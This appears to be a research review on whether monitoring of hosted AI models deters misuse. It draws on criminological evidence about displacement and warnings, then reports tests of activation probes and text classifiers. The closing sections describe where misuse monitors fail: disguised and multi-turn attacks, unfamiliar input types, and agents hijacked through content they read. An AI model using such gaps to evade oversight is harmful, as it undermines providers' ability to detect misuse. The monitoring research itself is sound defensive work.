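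These percentages are shares of evaluations, not estimates of how many offenders moved. An evaluation counted as showing displacement if two reviewers judged its evidence "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, and many of the designs were too weak for a confident judgement. In 13 studies where the sizes could be compared, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the original reduction. A pooled analysis of 20 studies of interventions in larger areas found no significant displacement or diffusion.

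Two cases are closer to AI misuse. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that offenders shifted to other likely crimes. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to make money. Both cases suggest that people may give up a convenient option when it becomes troublesome. But the Swedish measure made fraud harder as well as riskier, so it is weak evidence about the effect of being watched.

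### Whether people know the risk

In surveys, people who think punishment is likely report committing fewer crimes, and studies of policing find that extra police reduce crime. Neither kind of study shows that extra police change how likely people think punishment is. Nagin pointed out this gap in 1998 and in 2013 still listed measuring perceptions among the field's priorities.

Gary Kleck and several co-authors compared people's estimates of the risk of punishment with the actual risk. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, count four such studies, three of them by Kleck's group. None found any relationship between perceived and actual risk. Pickett and Roche argue that Nagin, Solow and Lum therefore had no good basis for recommending changes to policing. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, agrees that much recent work on deterrence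 rests on an unstated assumption that perceived and actual risk are closely connected.

Robert Apel and Nagin had already rejected the null results on methodological grounds, which Pickett and Roche call premature. Nagin's objection to judging police by the share of crimes they solve also applies here, so a survey could find no link between beliefs and arrest rates even if offenders judged particular situations well. Most people also have no plans to steal a car and no reason to know how often car thieves are caught.

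The two sides' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. Seeing an officer on the corner can deter a thief who doesn't know the city's arrest rate. Kleck's results are therefore weak evidence against deterrence by visible patrols, but stronger evidence against deterrence by measures that offenders cannot see. An AI company can improve a classifier or hire more reviewers without changing anything users see. If people do not notice large differences in arrest rates between places, they are unlikely to notice that a company now flags 90% of misuse instead of 80%.

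Tyler notes that deterrence relies heavily on ordinary people's tendency to overestimate the risk of being caught, which experience can correct. Police crackdowns usually reduce offending at first, but the effect often starts to fade before the crackdown ends. Nagin reports Lawrence Sherman's explanation that potential offenders learn by trial and error that they had overestimated the risk. Novices would therefore tend to perceive more risk than experienced offenders who have got away with it, and a warning should work best on people who have not yet tested it.

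A user of an AI service can quickly test whether misuse is punished by sending dozens of requests in an evening. If nothing happens, misuse will seem safe to the user, even if reviewers read the log a week later and ban the account.

Police have sometimes raised perceived risk by warning people directly. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, they called gang members to meetings and told them that the whole gang would face every available legal penalty for any serious violence. Evaluations of similar programmes elsewhere have had mixed results, and later estimates for High Point, North Carolina, were more modest than the very large effects first reported.

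### From streets to software

Displacement is limited in the physical world partly because moving is inconvenient. A burglar who leaves a familiar neighbourhood has to find new targets and escape routes, and a drug dealer may run into rivals who defend their territory. Someone who leaves a hosted model may only need to open an account elsewhere or, with more effort, download a model, without facing rivals.

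The capability gap has the opposite effect, since a burglar's tools work just as well in the next street. Displacement also depends on motivation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing observes that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, while career criminals are more likely to find another opportunity. The low counts of displacement are therefore a better guide to how someone who idly asks a chatbot for a scam email would behave than to how an extortion group would.

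CCTV can lead to an arrest and a conviction, but an account ban is often the only consequence of being caught misusing a hosted model. A provider that only closes accounts should therefore expect less deterrence than CCTV achieves at the same rate of detection. Tyler adds that deterrence works better against crimes committed for money than against those committed in anger, and that traditional deterrence has not been an effective way to end terrorism. Monitoring is therefore more likely to deter fraud than political violence.

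Diffusion of benefits, in which extra policing also reduces crime in neighbouring streets, may apply only partly to AI monitoring. It occurs because offenders are unsure how far the extra policing extends. Users may be similarly unsure whether a company's competitors also monitor use, but they would know that a model running offline on their own computer is not monitored.

Researchers can look for displaced burglaries in police records for the surrounding streets, but nobody keeps comparable records for privately run models. The Center warns that even the street studies may undercount displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

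## Experiments with warnings and known surveillance online

Online experiments resemble provider monitoring more closely than studies of patrols or cameras do, because the offender is at a computer and reads about the surveillance on a screen. In these experiments, warnings turned away many casual visitors to a dubious pornography site but had little effect on intruders who had already broken into a computer. Police advertisements had no consistent effect on attacks that people can order online.

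### Intruders on decoy computers

A honeypot is a decoy that researchers leave open to attack so that they can watch what intruders do. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up such computers at a large American university. Each one rejected login attempts until the intruder had made a preset number, then let the intruder in and either did or did not display a warning. Intruders could return for 30 days. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, and Testa and colleagues (2017) used much the same method. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives the main results:

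| Trial | Computers | Warning | No significant effect on | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues, first experiment | 86 | Use is monitored; evidence may go to the police | Leaving within five seconds; number of intrusions | Shorter intrusions |
| Wilson and colleagues | 660 | All activity is monitored and recorded | Entering commands; returning | None |
| Testa and colleagues | 502 | Same as in the first trial | Moving around the system; changing file permissions | None |

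CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective". In the first trial, the 42 computers with a warning had 520 intrusions, about 12 each, and the 44 without one had 451, about 10 each.

Wilson and colleagues also separated surveillance from knowledge of it by assigning the warning banner and the monitoring software independently. Some intruders saw the banner on computers without the software, and the software recorded others who had seen no banner. Only the banner could deter intruders, but computers with and without it both averaged about 4.5 intrusions.

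START, a research consortium, summarises this trial more favourably in *Surveillance banners reduce severity, not number, of hacking incidents*. Among intruders who spent more than 50 seconds on a computer, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to enter any commands. But if the banner drives some intruders away before 50 seconds, those who remain are not comparable with those who stayed on a computer without one, even though the trial assigned banners at random.

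The shorter intrusions in the first trial fit what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, where people still offend but change how they do it to reduce their risk. An intruder who leaves sooner may do less damage or do the same damage faster. Maimon and colleagues found that the banner shortened repeat intrusions less on computers with high bandwidth. Those computers are presumably worth more to an attacker, and in the payoff calculation a larger gain offsets more of the risk.

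It is also unclear how many people read the banners. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) mention the criticism that such studies cannot tell humans from bots. In Testa's trial, the computers admitted intruders only after 150 to 200 login attempts, which few people would type by hand, and intruders entered commands on only 221 of the 502 computers. Automated programs would not react to a warning, so the null results are weak evidence about how people respond to one. Similarly, a script that sends prompts through an API would bypass a notice on a chatbot's web page.

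The trials may also not be fully independent. Maimon and colleagues ran a second experiment on 502 computers, the same number as in Testa's trial, so the two papers probably share data.

### Messages about harm and about being traced

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, studied people who had not yet reached the material they were looking for. The researchers ran a working bodybuilding website aimed at young Australian men and placed a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography on it. The pornography stood in for child sexual abuse material, which they could not legally or ethically use. According to CrimeSolutions, participants did not know they were in a study.

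Of the 419 people who clicked on the advertisement, 100 went straight to the fake site's entrance page. The others first saw one of four full-screen warnings, chosen at random. One warning was about harm to viewers, and another was about harm to the women shown. The third said that police may obtain IP addresses to track users, and the fourth said that viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

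Among people who saw no warning, 27% did not try to enter the site. That share was 52% among those warned about arrest, about 49% among those warned about tracing (estimated from the published odds ratio), and 38% among those who saw the weaker of the two harm messages.

The tracing message is the closest to provider monitoring, and its increase of 22 percentage points is much larger than any effect of the banners. Some of that increase probably had nothing to do with the police, because every warning also interrupted the visit and began by telling people that the women might look younger than they were. The control group had neither.

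Comparing the tracing message with the harm messages removes those differences. The share of people who turned back was 11 percentage points higher with the tracing message than with the weaker harm message, but with 81 people in one group and at most 74 in the other, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers tested each message only against no message. The trial therefore shows that warnings work, but not that fear of being traced works better than an appeal to conscience. The researchers also did not follow the people who turned back, some of whom may have looked for similar material elsewhere.

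A second trial on the same website advertised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. CrimeSolutions reports that 60% of the control group tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The message carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator but did not mention surveillance.

A much larger study covers people searching for child sexual abuse material itself. Since February 2021, Pornhub users in the UK whose search terms suggest they are looking for it have seen a warning that refers them to an anonymous helpline. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies that offered the same help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that about 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered the warning in July 2021, before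 the chatbot was added, and about 80 in July 2022, while it was running. In July 2023, when the chatbot was temporarily off, the figure was about 88.

Scanlan and colleagues call this a clear deterrence effect, which seems too strong. They had no baseline data from before the warning appeared. The site had also changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before it switched off the chatbot. After the chatbot came back, the rate of such searches did not differ significantly from the rate with the warning alone.

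The behaviour of individual users is just as hard to interpret. Almost 82% of the 2.2 million browsing sessions with a warning had only one warning, but some of those people would have searched only once anyway. The data covered sessions rather than people, so the same person could appear several times. In 5,637 sessions, users continued despite repeated warnings.

People whose first action on the site was a suspect search usually stayed and watched other videos. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that these users may not have found the search function useful. If so, the result is closer to the effect of a refusal than to deterrence. The researchers do not know whether users went on to other websites or the dark web.

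### Advertisements to would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or game server with traffic so that legitimate users cannot reach it. Customers with little technical skill can order one from an attack-for-hire service. Since 2018 the UK's National Crime Agency has bought search advertisements that appear when people look for such services. The advertisements warn that the attacks are illegal and link to a page describing the penalties and legal alternatives in computer security. Collier and colleagues (2019) found that the first campaign may have stopped demand for attacks from rising for seven or eight months.

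Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later advertising campaigns in six countries. They recorded attacks with about 100 sensors disguised as servers that attackers exploit, and compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in three or four similar countries without advertisements. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the advertisements had no effect.

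| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January–April 2021 | +6% | 0.65 |
| Netherlands, August–December 2021 | +30% | 0.03 |
| Denmark, December 2021–March 2022 | −27% | 0.11 |
| Finland, same period | +14% | 0.57 |
| Norway, same period but cut short | −7% | 0.74 |
| Portugal, same period | −36% | 0.02 |
| Sweden, same period | +3% | 0.84 |

One of the two statistically significant results is a decrease in attacks and the other is an increase, so the table gives little support to the claim that advertisements reduce attacks. A modest benefit is still possible, because the estimates were so imprecise that even a 27% fall in Denmark could have been due to chance.

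The sensors also recorded the victims' locations, not the attackers'. In data from one attack-for-hire service, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical and the advertisements had prevented a fifth of domestic attacks, the recorded total would have fallen by only about 10%, a drop the study would probably have missed.

The study has one advantage over the decoy trials because its sensors recorded attacks whichever service the customer had used, so a customer who switched sellers would not count as deterred. Attack counts can also change when the police close these services, though the comparison countries should account for some of that.

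Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the UK's result may have been better because British officers were visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them during the same period. The visits may have worked because they showed people that the police knew who they were, which neither an advertisement nor a ban on an anonymous account does.

Advertisements can also attract attention without changing behaviour. In the first Dutch campaign, messages about spoiling games for friends drew more engagement than legal warnings, but the number of attacks barely changed.

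### Which offenders these samples resemble

The visitors to Prichard's site most resemble the novice in the earlier payoff table, because they had followed an advertisement on a fitness website and lost very little by turning back. A prominent notice might well put off many casual chatbot users too.

The human intruders on the decoy computers had already committed an offence and had the tools to do it again elsewhere. They resemble the professional with disposable accounts, because losing access to one computer mattered little to them.

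Customers of attack-for-hire services are probably the best match for people who would pay for a hosted model to help with a crime. They tend to be young and unskilled, and they need someone else's infrastructure. But the evidence about them is the least conclusive.

None of these samples represents people for whom exposure would have severe consequences. Such people would probably notice a surveillance warning and take it seriously, but they would also be the most likely to have an alternative ready. The closest large experiment involved people who had already taken steps to hide. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on warnings shown by Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations. Over 140 days in 2025, more than 3 million searches for child sexual abuse material triggered a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme, and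 the warning's wording affected how many people engaged with the programme. This shows that some people who hide still respond to messages, but not that they fear being traced, which Tor makes difficult.

### Lawful users

Warnings about surveillance also affect people who are doing nothing wrong. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Page views had been rising but dropped after the disclosures and kept declining.

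In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's published search trends and had people rate how sensitive the search terms were. Searches fell most for terms rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to interest the government. Some of the decline was in searches about health.

Neither study had a randomised control group, and other events could explain some of the change. For example, interest in terrorism was probably unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and would have faded anyway. Still, the two studies used different data, and both suggest that people avoid sensitive subjects when they learn that someone may be watching, even if they have no realistic chance of being punished.

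This is a drawback of announced monitoring, and it also makes a provider's logs harder to interpret. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a hosted model about malware each month and 100 of them intend to misuse the answers. If an announcement deters 30 of those 100 and only 5% of the other 9,900, 525 fewer people ask, 495 of whom had lawful reasons. A provider that counted the whole decline as deterred misuse would overstate it more than seventeenfold, before allowing for displacement.

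### What chatbot users do when observed

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who make malicious requests to a chatbot behave differently when they know a company logs or reviews their conversations. The closest experiments studied ordinary users under other kinds of observation.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) recruited 127 Americans for two short conversations with a chatbot, about a day apart. One version of the chatbot introduced itself as a stranger that would forget the conversation. The other was a companion that would remember it and that displayed the first conversation during the second. Each participant talked to the same version both times, once about hobbies and once about loneliness, in random order.

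People who talked about loneliness first were more comfortable with the forgetful chatbot, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. There was no such difference among people who talked about hobbies first. People did not report being significantly more honest with either chatbot. Their replies to the forgetful chatbot averaged 84 words, compared with 71 for the other, but that difference was not significant either.

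The experiment suggests that a promise to forget can make people more comfortable without much changing what they write. It did not isolate the effect of memory, because a stranger and a companion also differ in other ways. Participants knew that they were in a study, and nobody told them that a company employee might read their answers. The researchers logged the messages in both groups but did not inspect the content.

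In another experiment, people did behave differently when observed by someone who could judge them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers made an initial choice and then received an AI recommendation. They switched to the recommended answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private, but in 26.2% when an evaluator could see it, and they performed worse as a result.

Those workers resemble the bank employees whose employer receives alerts about their use of a hosted model. If fear of looking dependent on AI can change people's behavior, fear of dismissal could plausibly change it more. But the workers were avoiding embarrassment over legitimate use, and the experiment does not show whether they would have used a private chatbot if one had been available.

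Most chatbots give users much less notice than these experiments did. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every provider studied reserves the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Even that warning is meant to keep people from entering confidential information, not to deter misuse. Many users may therefore never think about monitoring when they make a request, and the large effect of Prichard's full-screen messages is a poor guide to the effect of a clause in a privacy policy.

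A provider could test a more prominent notice fairly easily by showing it to a random half of the accounts its classifiers flag and comparing how often users in each half try again.

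## What happened when one source was closed or restricted

In the warning experiments, researchers could not track most people after they turned back. When the police close an illegal service or a company shuts out a community, researchers can often measure activity at the alternatives too. The number of attacks ordered online recovered within weeks of police seizures, while two communities that left Reddit for their own websites shrank for months. After a drug company made a painkiller harder to misuse, heroin deaths replaced the deaths the change prevented.

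Monitoring, unlike closure, leaves a service open to anyone willing to risk detection. These cases therefore help estimate how many people would switch to an alternative if they left a hosted model, but not how many would leave because of monitoring.

### Attack-for-hire services

Police have repeatedly closed attack-for-hire services like those described in the last section. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two later waves of seizures, using four sources of attack data.

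| Event | Estimated change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its section for these services | −30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018: police close Webstresser, then the largest service | −21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web domains | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: the FBI seizes 49 domains, taking half of the services offline | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
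| May 2023: US authorities seize 13 more domains | No clear effect | – |

The forum's decision had the longest effect, even though it didn't shut down any services. It removed the place where customers found and compared sellers, so many customers may not have known where else to look. But police in 13 countries also arrested 34 people during those 13 weeks, which may explain part of the fall.

The December 2018 seizures show displacement most clearly. Three large services had dominated the market, and the FBI closed two of them. As the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports that one seized service had a new domain among the million most popular websites within three days, and that the researchers' old account still worked there.

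The two research teams disagree about how much those seizures helped. *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary of the Kopp study on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, concludes that seizing the websites does not help victims, because the machines that carry the attacks probably stay online. Collier and colleagues suggest that the Kopp team found a smaller fall because it studied only a few months and could not adjust for seasonal changes. Collier's longer series is probably more reliable, but it still shows attacks growing again from March 2019, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name.

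The 2022 seizures show that a closed service's own figures can overstate how much misuse has fallen. Of the 48 services affected, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by at most about 40% and recovered within roughly six weeks. The two largest services survived both waves of seizures, and new small ones opened.

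Even the six-week fall may not have been entirely due to the police seizures, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four data sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

The police also tried to frighten customers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack-for-hire sites, let people register, and then told them that the agency ran the site. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the same study, calls the worry that the next site might belong to the police "a powerful deterrent". Vu and colleagues found that users of a hacking forum talked more about arrest than they had five years earlier, and now rarely described the services as legal. Attack numbers recovered anyway, perhaps because the forum's users were no longer a large part of the customer base.

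### The market that the police ran

Darknet markets are anonymous online marketplaces, mostly for drugs, and closing them has rarely had a lasting effect. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, a 2014 police operation. The study found fewer active dealers and somewhat less drug buying for about two months. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites research showing that total trade grew after police closed the Silk Road market and its successor.

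In July 2017 the FBI took AlphaBay, a leading market, offline without revealing that it had done so. Many of its users fled to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and turned off the encryption of private messages to read details such as street addresses. Then they closed it and announced what they had done.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh studied the 220 sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August 2017. They used a search engine that linked sellers across markets by username or by PGP key, a cryptographic key that helps customers check whom they are dealing with. Half of the new sellers came from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable past.

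Of the 131 sellers with a known past, two-thirds had kept both their username and their key. The number of sellers arriving from AlphaBay levelled off after Hansa closed, while the number with no known past kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of the sellers with no known past were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. Doing so also meant losing the reputation that attracted customers, so the operation may have made crime less profitable even for sellers who carried on.

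The evidence for this is only suggestive. Some of the sellers with no known history may really have been new to the trade. Hansa was also small, so few of its sellers could have moved anyway. The Dutch police revealed their control of Hansa on the same day that the FBI admitted closing AlphaBay, so it is hard to separate the effect of covert surveillance from the effect of learning that the police had closed both markets.

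The study also does not show how many sellers gave up. Dream Market's forum grew from about 10,000 users to almost 20,000 in nine months, whereas the US government put AlphaBay's membership at more than 240,000 buyers and sellers. The rest of AlphaBay's members may have stopped trading, gone to other markets or not joined the forum.

### Communities that left Reddit

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that were shut out of Reddit, a website of user-run forums, and moved to sites of their own. Reddit banned r/Incels, an anti-feminist forum for men without partners, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site,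 leaving out about two weeks on either side of the move.

Daily posts fell to 55% below their previous average in the Trump community and 73% below in the Incel one. The number of active users fell further, and fewer newcomers arrived. Posting in the Trump community stayed low for about three months, then rose sharply after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

The people who remained posted more often than the average member had before the ban because they had always been unusually active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched users who had kept the same username and found that those from the Trump community had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members. For the Incels, the figures were 320 and 20. Both groups posted less after moving than before.

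The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that an automated classifier rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase. The Incel community showed no significant change.

A community can become more hostile and still produce fewer hostile posts. If the 42% increase had applied to all posts while their number fell by 55%, toxic posts would have fallen by more than a third, to 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 of their earlier number. Post counts don't measure whether the remaining members became more dangerous offline. They also exclude activity that moved to a third site, so the fall in posting is an upper limit on how much activity ended.

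### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that slowly releases an opioid called oxycodone. People misused it by crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it without public notice, and at the same price, with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The change resembles a model's refusal more than monitoring, because it made the drug harder to misuse without making anyone more likely to be caught.

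*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used statistical tests to find the month when each trend changed. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Over the next four years, the heroin death rate quadrupled. When the researchers added heroin and other opioid deaths together, they found no reduction, because a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

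They also divided the states by their number of heroin deaths before 2010, as a sign of how easily people could get heroin, and by how much oxycodone people had used. Heroin deaths rose most in states above the median on both measures. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, similarly found the largest increases in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

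Not everyone accepts that the new pill caused the shift to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence on causes mixed and cites research that dates the shift to before 2010. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a review of the Canadian debate, accepts that such pills reduce injecting and snorting but reports that their population-wide benefit is heavily disputed. Some people had probably begun to switch earlier, but the sudden rise in heroin deaths is hard to explain without the reformulation, given the timing and the pattern across states.

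Heroin deaths can replace pill deaths one for one even if only some users switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people misuse a pill that kills 1% of them a year, or three people, and that heroin kills 3% of its users a year. If 200 of the 300 stop and 100 move to heroin, there are still three deaths a year. A restriction can therefore lead most people to stop and still save no lives, which is the harmful displacement that the earlier payoff calculation allowed for.

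### Four features that shaped the outcome

The cases differ in how good the substitute was, how hard it was for people to switch, whether anyone could observe them afterwards, and whether casual users quit.

| Case | Closeness of the substitute | Cost of switching | Who could observe the new place | Casual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-for-hire services | Almost identical | A new account and a few dollars | Researchers and police | Many probably left |
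| Darknet markets | Almost identical | For some sellers, their reputation | Researchers and police | Not measured |
| Reddit communities | Same subject, smaller audience | A new account | Anyone | Many left |
| OxyContin | Similar effect, more dangerous | Finding an illegal supplier | Health authorities, partly through death records | Not measured |

Attack numbers recovered quickly because one attack-for-hire service is much like another. Open-weight models will be close substitutes for hosted models in some kinds of misuse but not in others. Switching may make little difference to a fraudster who wants scam emails, but a great deal to someone who needs the best available model to find an unknown software flaw. Monitoring should therefore displace more of the simple misuse to open-weight models, and displacement should grow as the capability gap between open-weight and hosted models narrows.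 Researchers could test this by checking whether harm rises most in the tasks for which open-weight models are nearly as good, much as Evans and colleagues compared states.

When PayPal closed the accounts of attack-for-hire services, only 11% of one service's PayPal customers switched to paying in Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The other 89% did not necessarily give up, since some may have found a service that still took PayPal. Still, the result suggests that having to install a model would deter many novices who would readily open an account with a second provider.

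Much of the effort of switching is needed only once, however. The services that returned typically took eight hours to get a newly registered domain working after the 2022 seizures, but only two after the 2023 seizures. Their customers had adapted as well, since visits to the replacement sites fell by 70% in the second wave but recovered within two weeks. Similarly, people who have already learned to run a model themselves would have done much of the work of switching.

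Hansa's effect on sellers depended on their suspicion that the next market might also be under surveillance. People who move to an open-weight model on someone else's servers may have the same worry, because they cannot easily tell who runs the servers or what is recorded. The OxyContin case is the closest match for people who run the model offline, because much of the evidence that users moved to heroin came from death records. Moves to offline models may likewise show up mainly in the harm to victims.

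The loss of casual users is the most encouraging result for providers. Of the internet addresses that visited the seized attack-for-hire sites, about 75% visited only one, and only about 2% of visits used tools that hide the user's address, so the visitors were mostly not careful professionals. Vu and colleagues argue that leaving such attacks to a few skilled people would be "a significant policy 'win'". Leaving AI misuse to a few skilled people would be a similar win only if casual offenders, rather than a few committed groups, caused most of the harm.

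### A copy that nobody can take down

The comparison with AI fails most clearly once someone has downloaded a model. US authorities could seize nine attack-for-hire services a second time because the services had to be on the public internet to reach customers. A model running on a private computer doesn't have to be on the public internet. Removing the model from download sites would prevent some new copies, but existing copies would keep working.

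The substitutes in these cases also had problems when people moved. Collier and colleagues found that an influx of customers could overwhelm the smaller attack services until they stopped working properly. A forum with half its members is less attractive, and a seller with no reputation has fewer buyers. A private model works just as well no matter how many other people download it, so moving to one may be easier than these cases suggest.

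Fewer users may move to open-weight models than the closures would imply. AlphaBay's users had to leave because the market was gone, but a banned user can often open another account on the same hosted model, and may well do so while that model is much better than the alternatives.

That advantage may not last. The attack services that replaced the seized ones were roughly as good, but next year's open-weight models will probably be better than this year's. Someone who gives up today because the available models are too weak may commit the crime later with a better one.

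## Tests of monitors and of open-weight substitutes

Whether an offender stays with a hosted model, switches to an open-weight one or gives up depends largely on the chance of being caught and on how much less useful the open-weight model is. Researchers have begun to measure both. Monitors catch most of the misuse in recent tests, but misuse is probably so rare in real traffic that false alarms could outnumber true ones by hundreds to one. An offender's risk would then depend mainly on how many flags people have time to review. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by roughly four to eight months, which matters a great deal for some crimes and hardly at all for others.

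### Text classifiers, probes and account histories

The most direct way to monitor a model is to have a second language model read each conversation and rate how harmful it is. These text classifiers handle unfamiliar material fairly well but are expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every conversation this way could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first.

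An activation probe avoids most of that cost. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode features of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise activation patterns that accompany misuse. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running Google's probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the monitor.

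Google also combined the two methods, using the probe to classify clear cases and a language model to classify uncertain ones. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the estimates were imprecise. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

Providers can also review many of an account's sessions together. This helps because misuse spread over many innocuous requests is harder to detect, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025).

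### What the monitors caught

A monitor usually produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold for raising a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate work, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from AI agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of legitimate sessions in a separate validation set. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text classifier, caught 72.7% under the same limit.

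The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because one language model labelled both its training passages and the test passages by the same procedure. Kimi K3 was given only a written policy to follow.

The 5% limit also overstates how often ordinary sessions would be flagged, because many of the legitimate sessions in the validation set were hard to tell from misuse. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 everyday coding sessions. Three text classifiers flagged even fewer, at most 0.09%, though they judged whole sessions while the probe checked every word as it appeared.

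Text classifiers also did better than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of legitimate security questions. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. A provider with few reviewers might well prefer Kimi K3 for such requests, since it would produce about a seventh fewer true flags but over 90% fewer false ones.

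Google's results show how much a monitor's performance depends on what it monitors. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, both applied to the same text.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
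| Attacks that developed over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attack requests missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They also found that probes can fail badly on types of input that were not in their training data. One simple design missed 99% of attacks in one such type, compared with 14% in a type it was trained on.

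In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether and when monitors raise the alarm. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. In some harmful transcripts, the user led the agent step by step towards a harmful goal. In others, an outsider hijacked the agent through something it read, such as an email. Only the first kind has much to do with deterring customers, because the customer is the victim in the second.

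Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the step-by-step cases with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. But in only 14–50% of cases, the first flag came after the agent's first harmful act but before it completed its goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one followed nothing harmful.

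An early flag is useful if it leads someone to keep watching the conversation, but it is a poor basis for a ban or a report to the police, because a reviewer may see nothing at that point that breaks the rules.

With most of the models tested, the monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider that wanted to deter misuse might count them as correct, since a refused request can be good evidence of what the user intended, but they would still take up reviewers' time.

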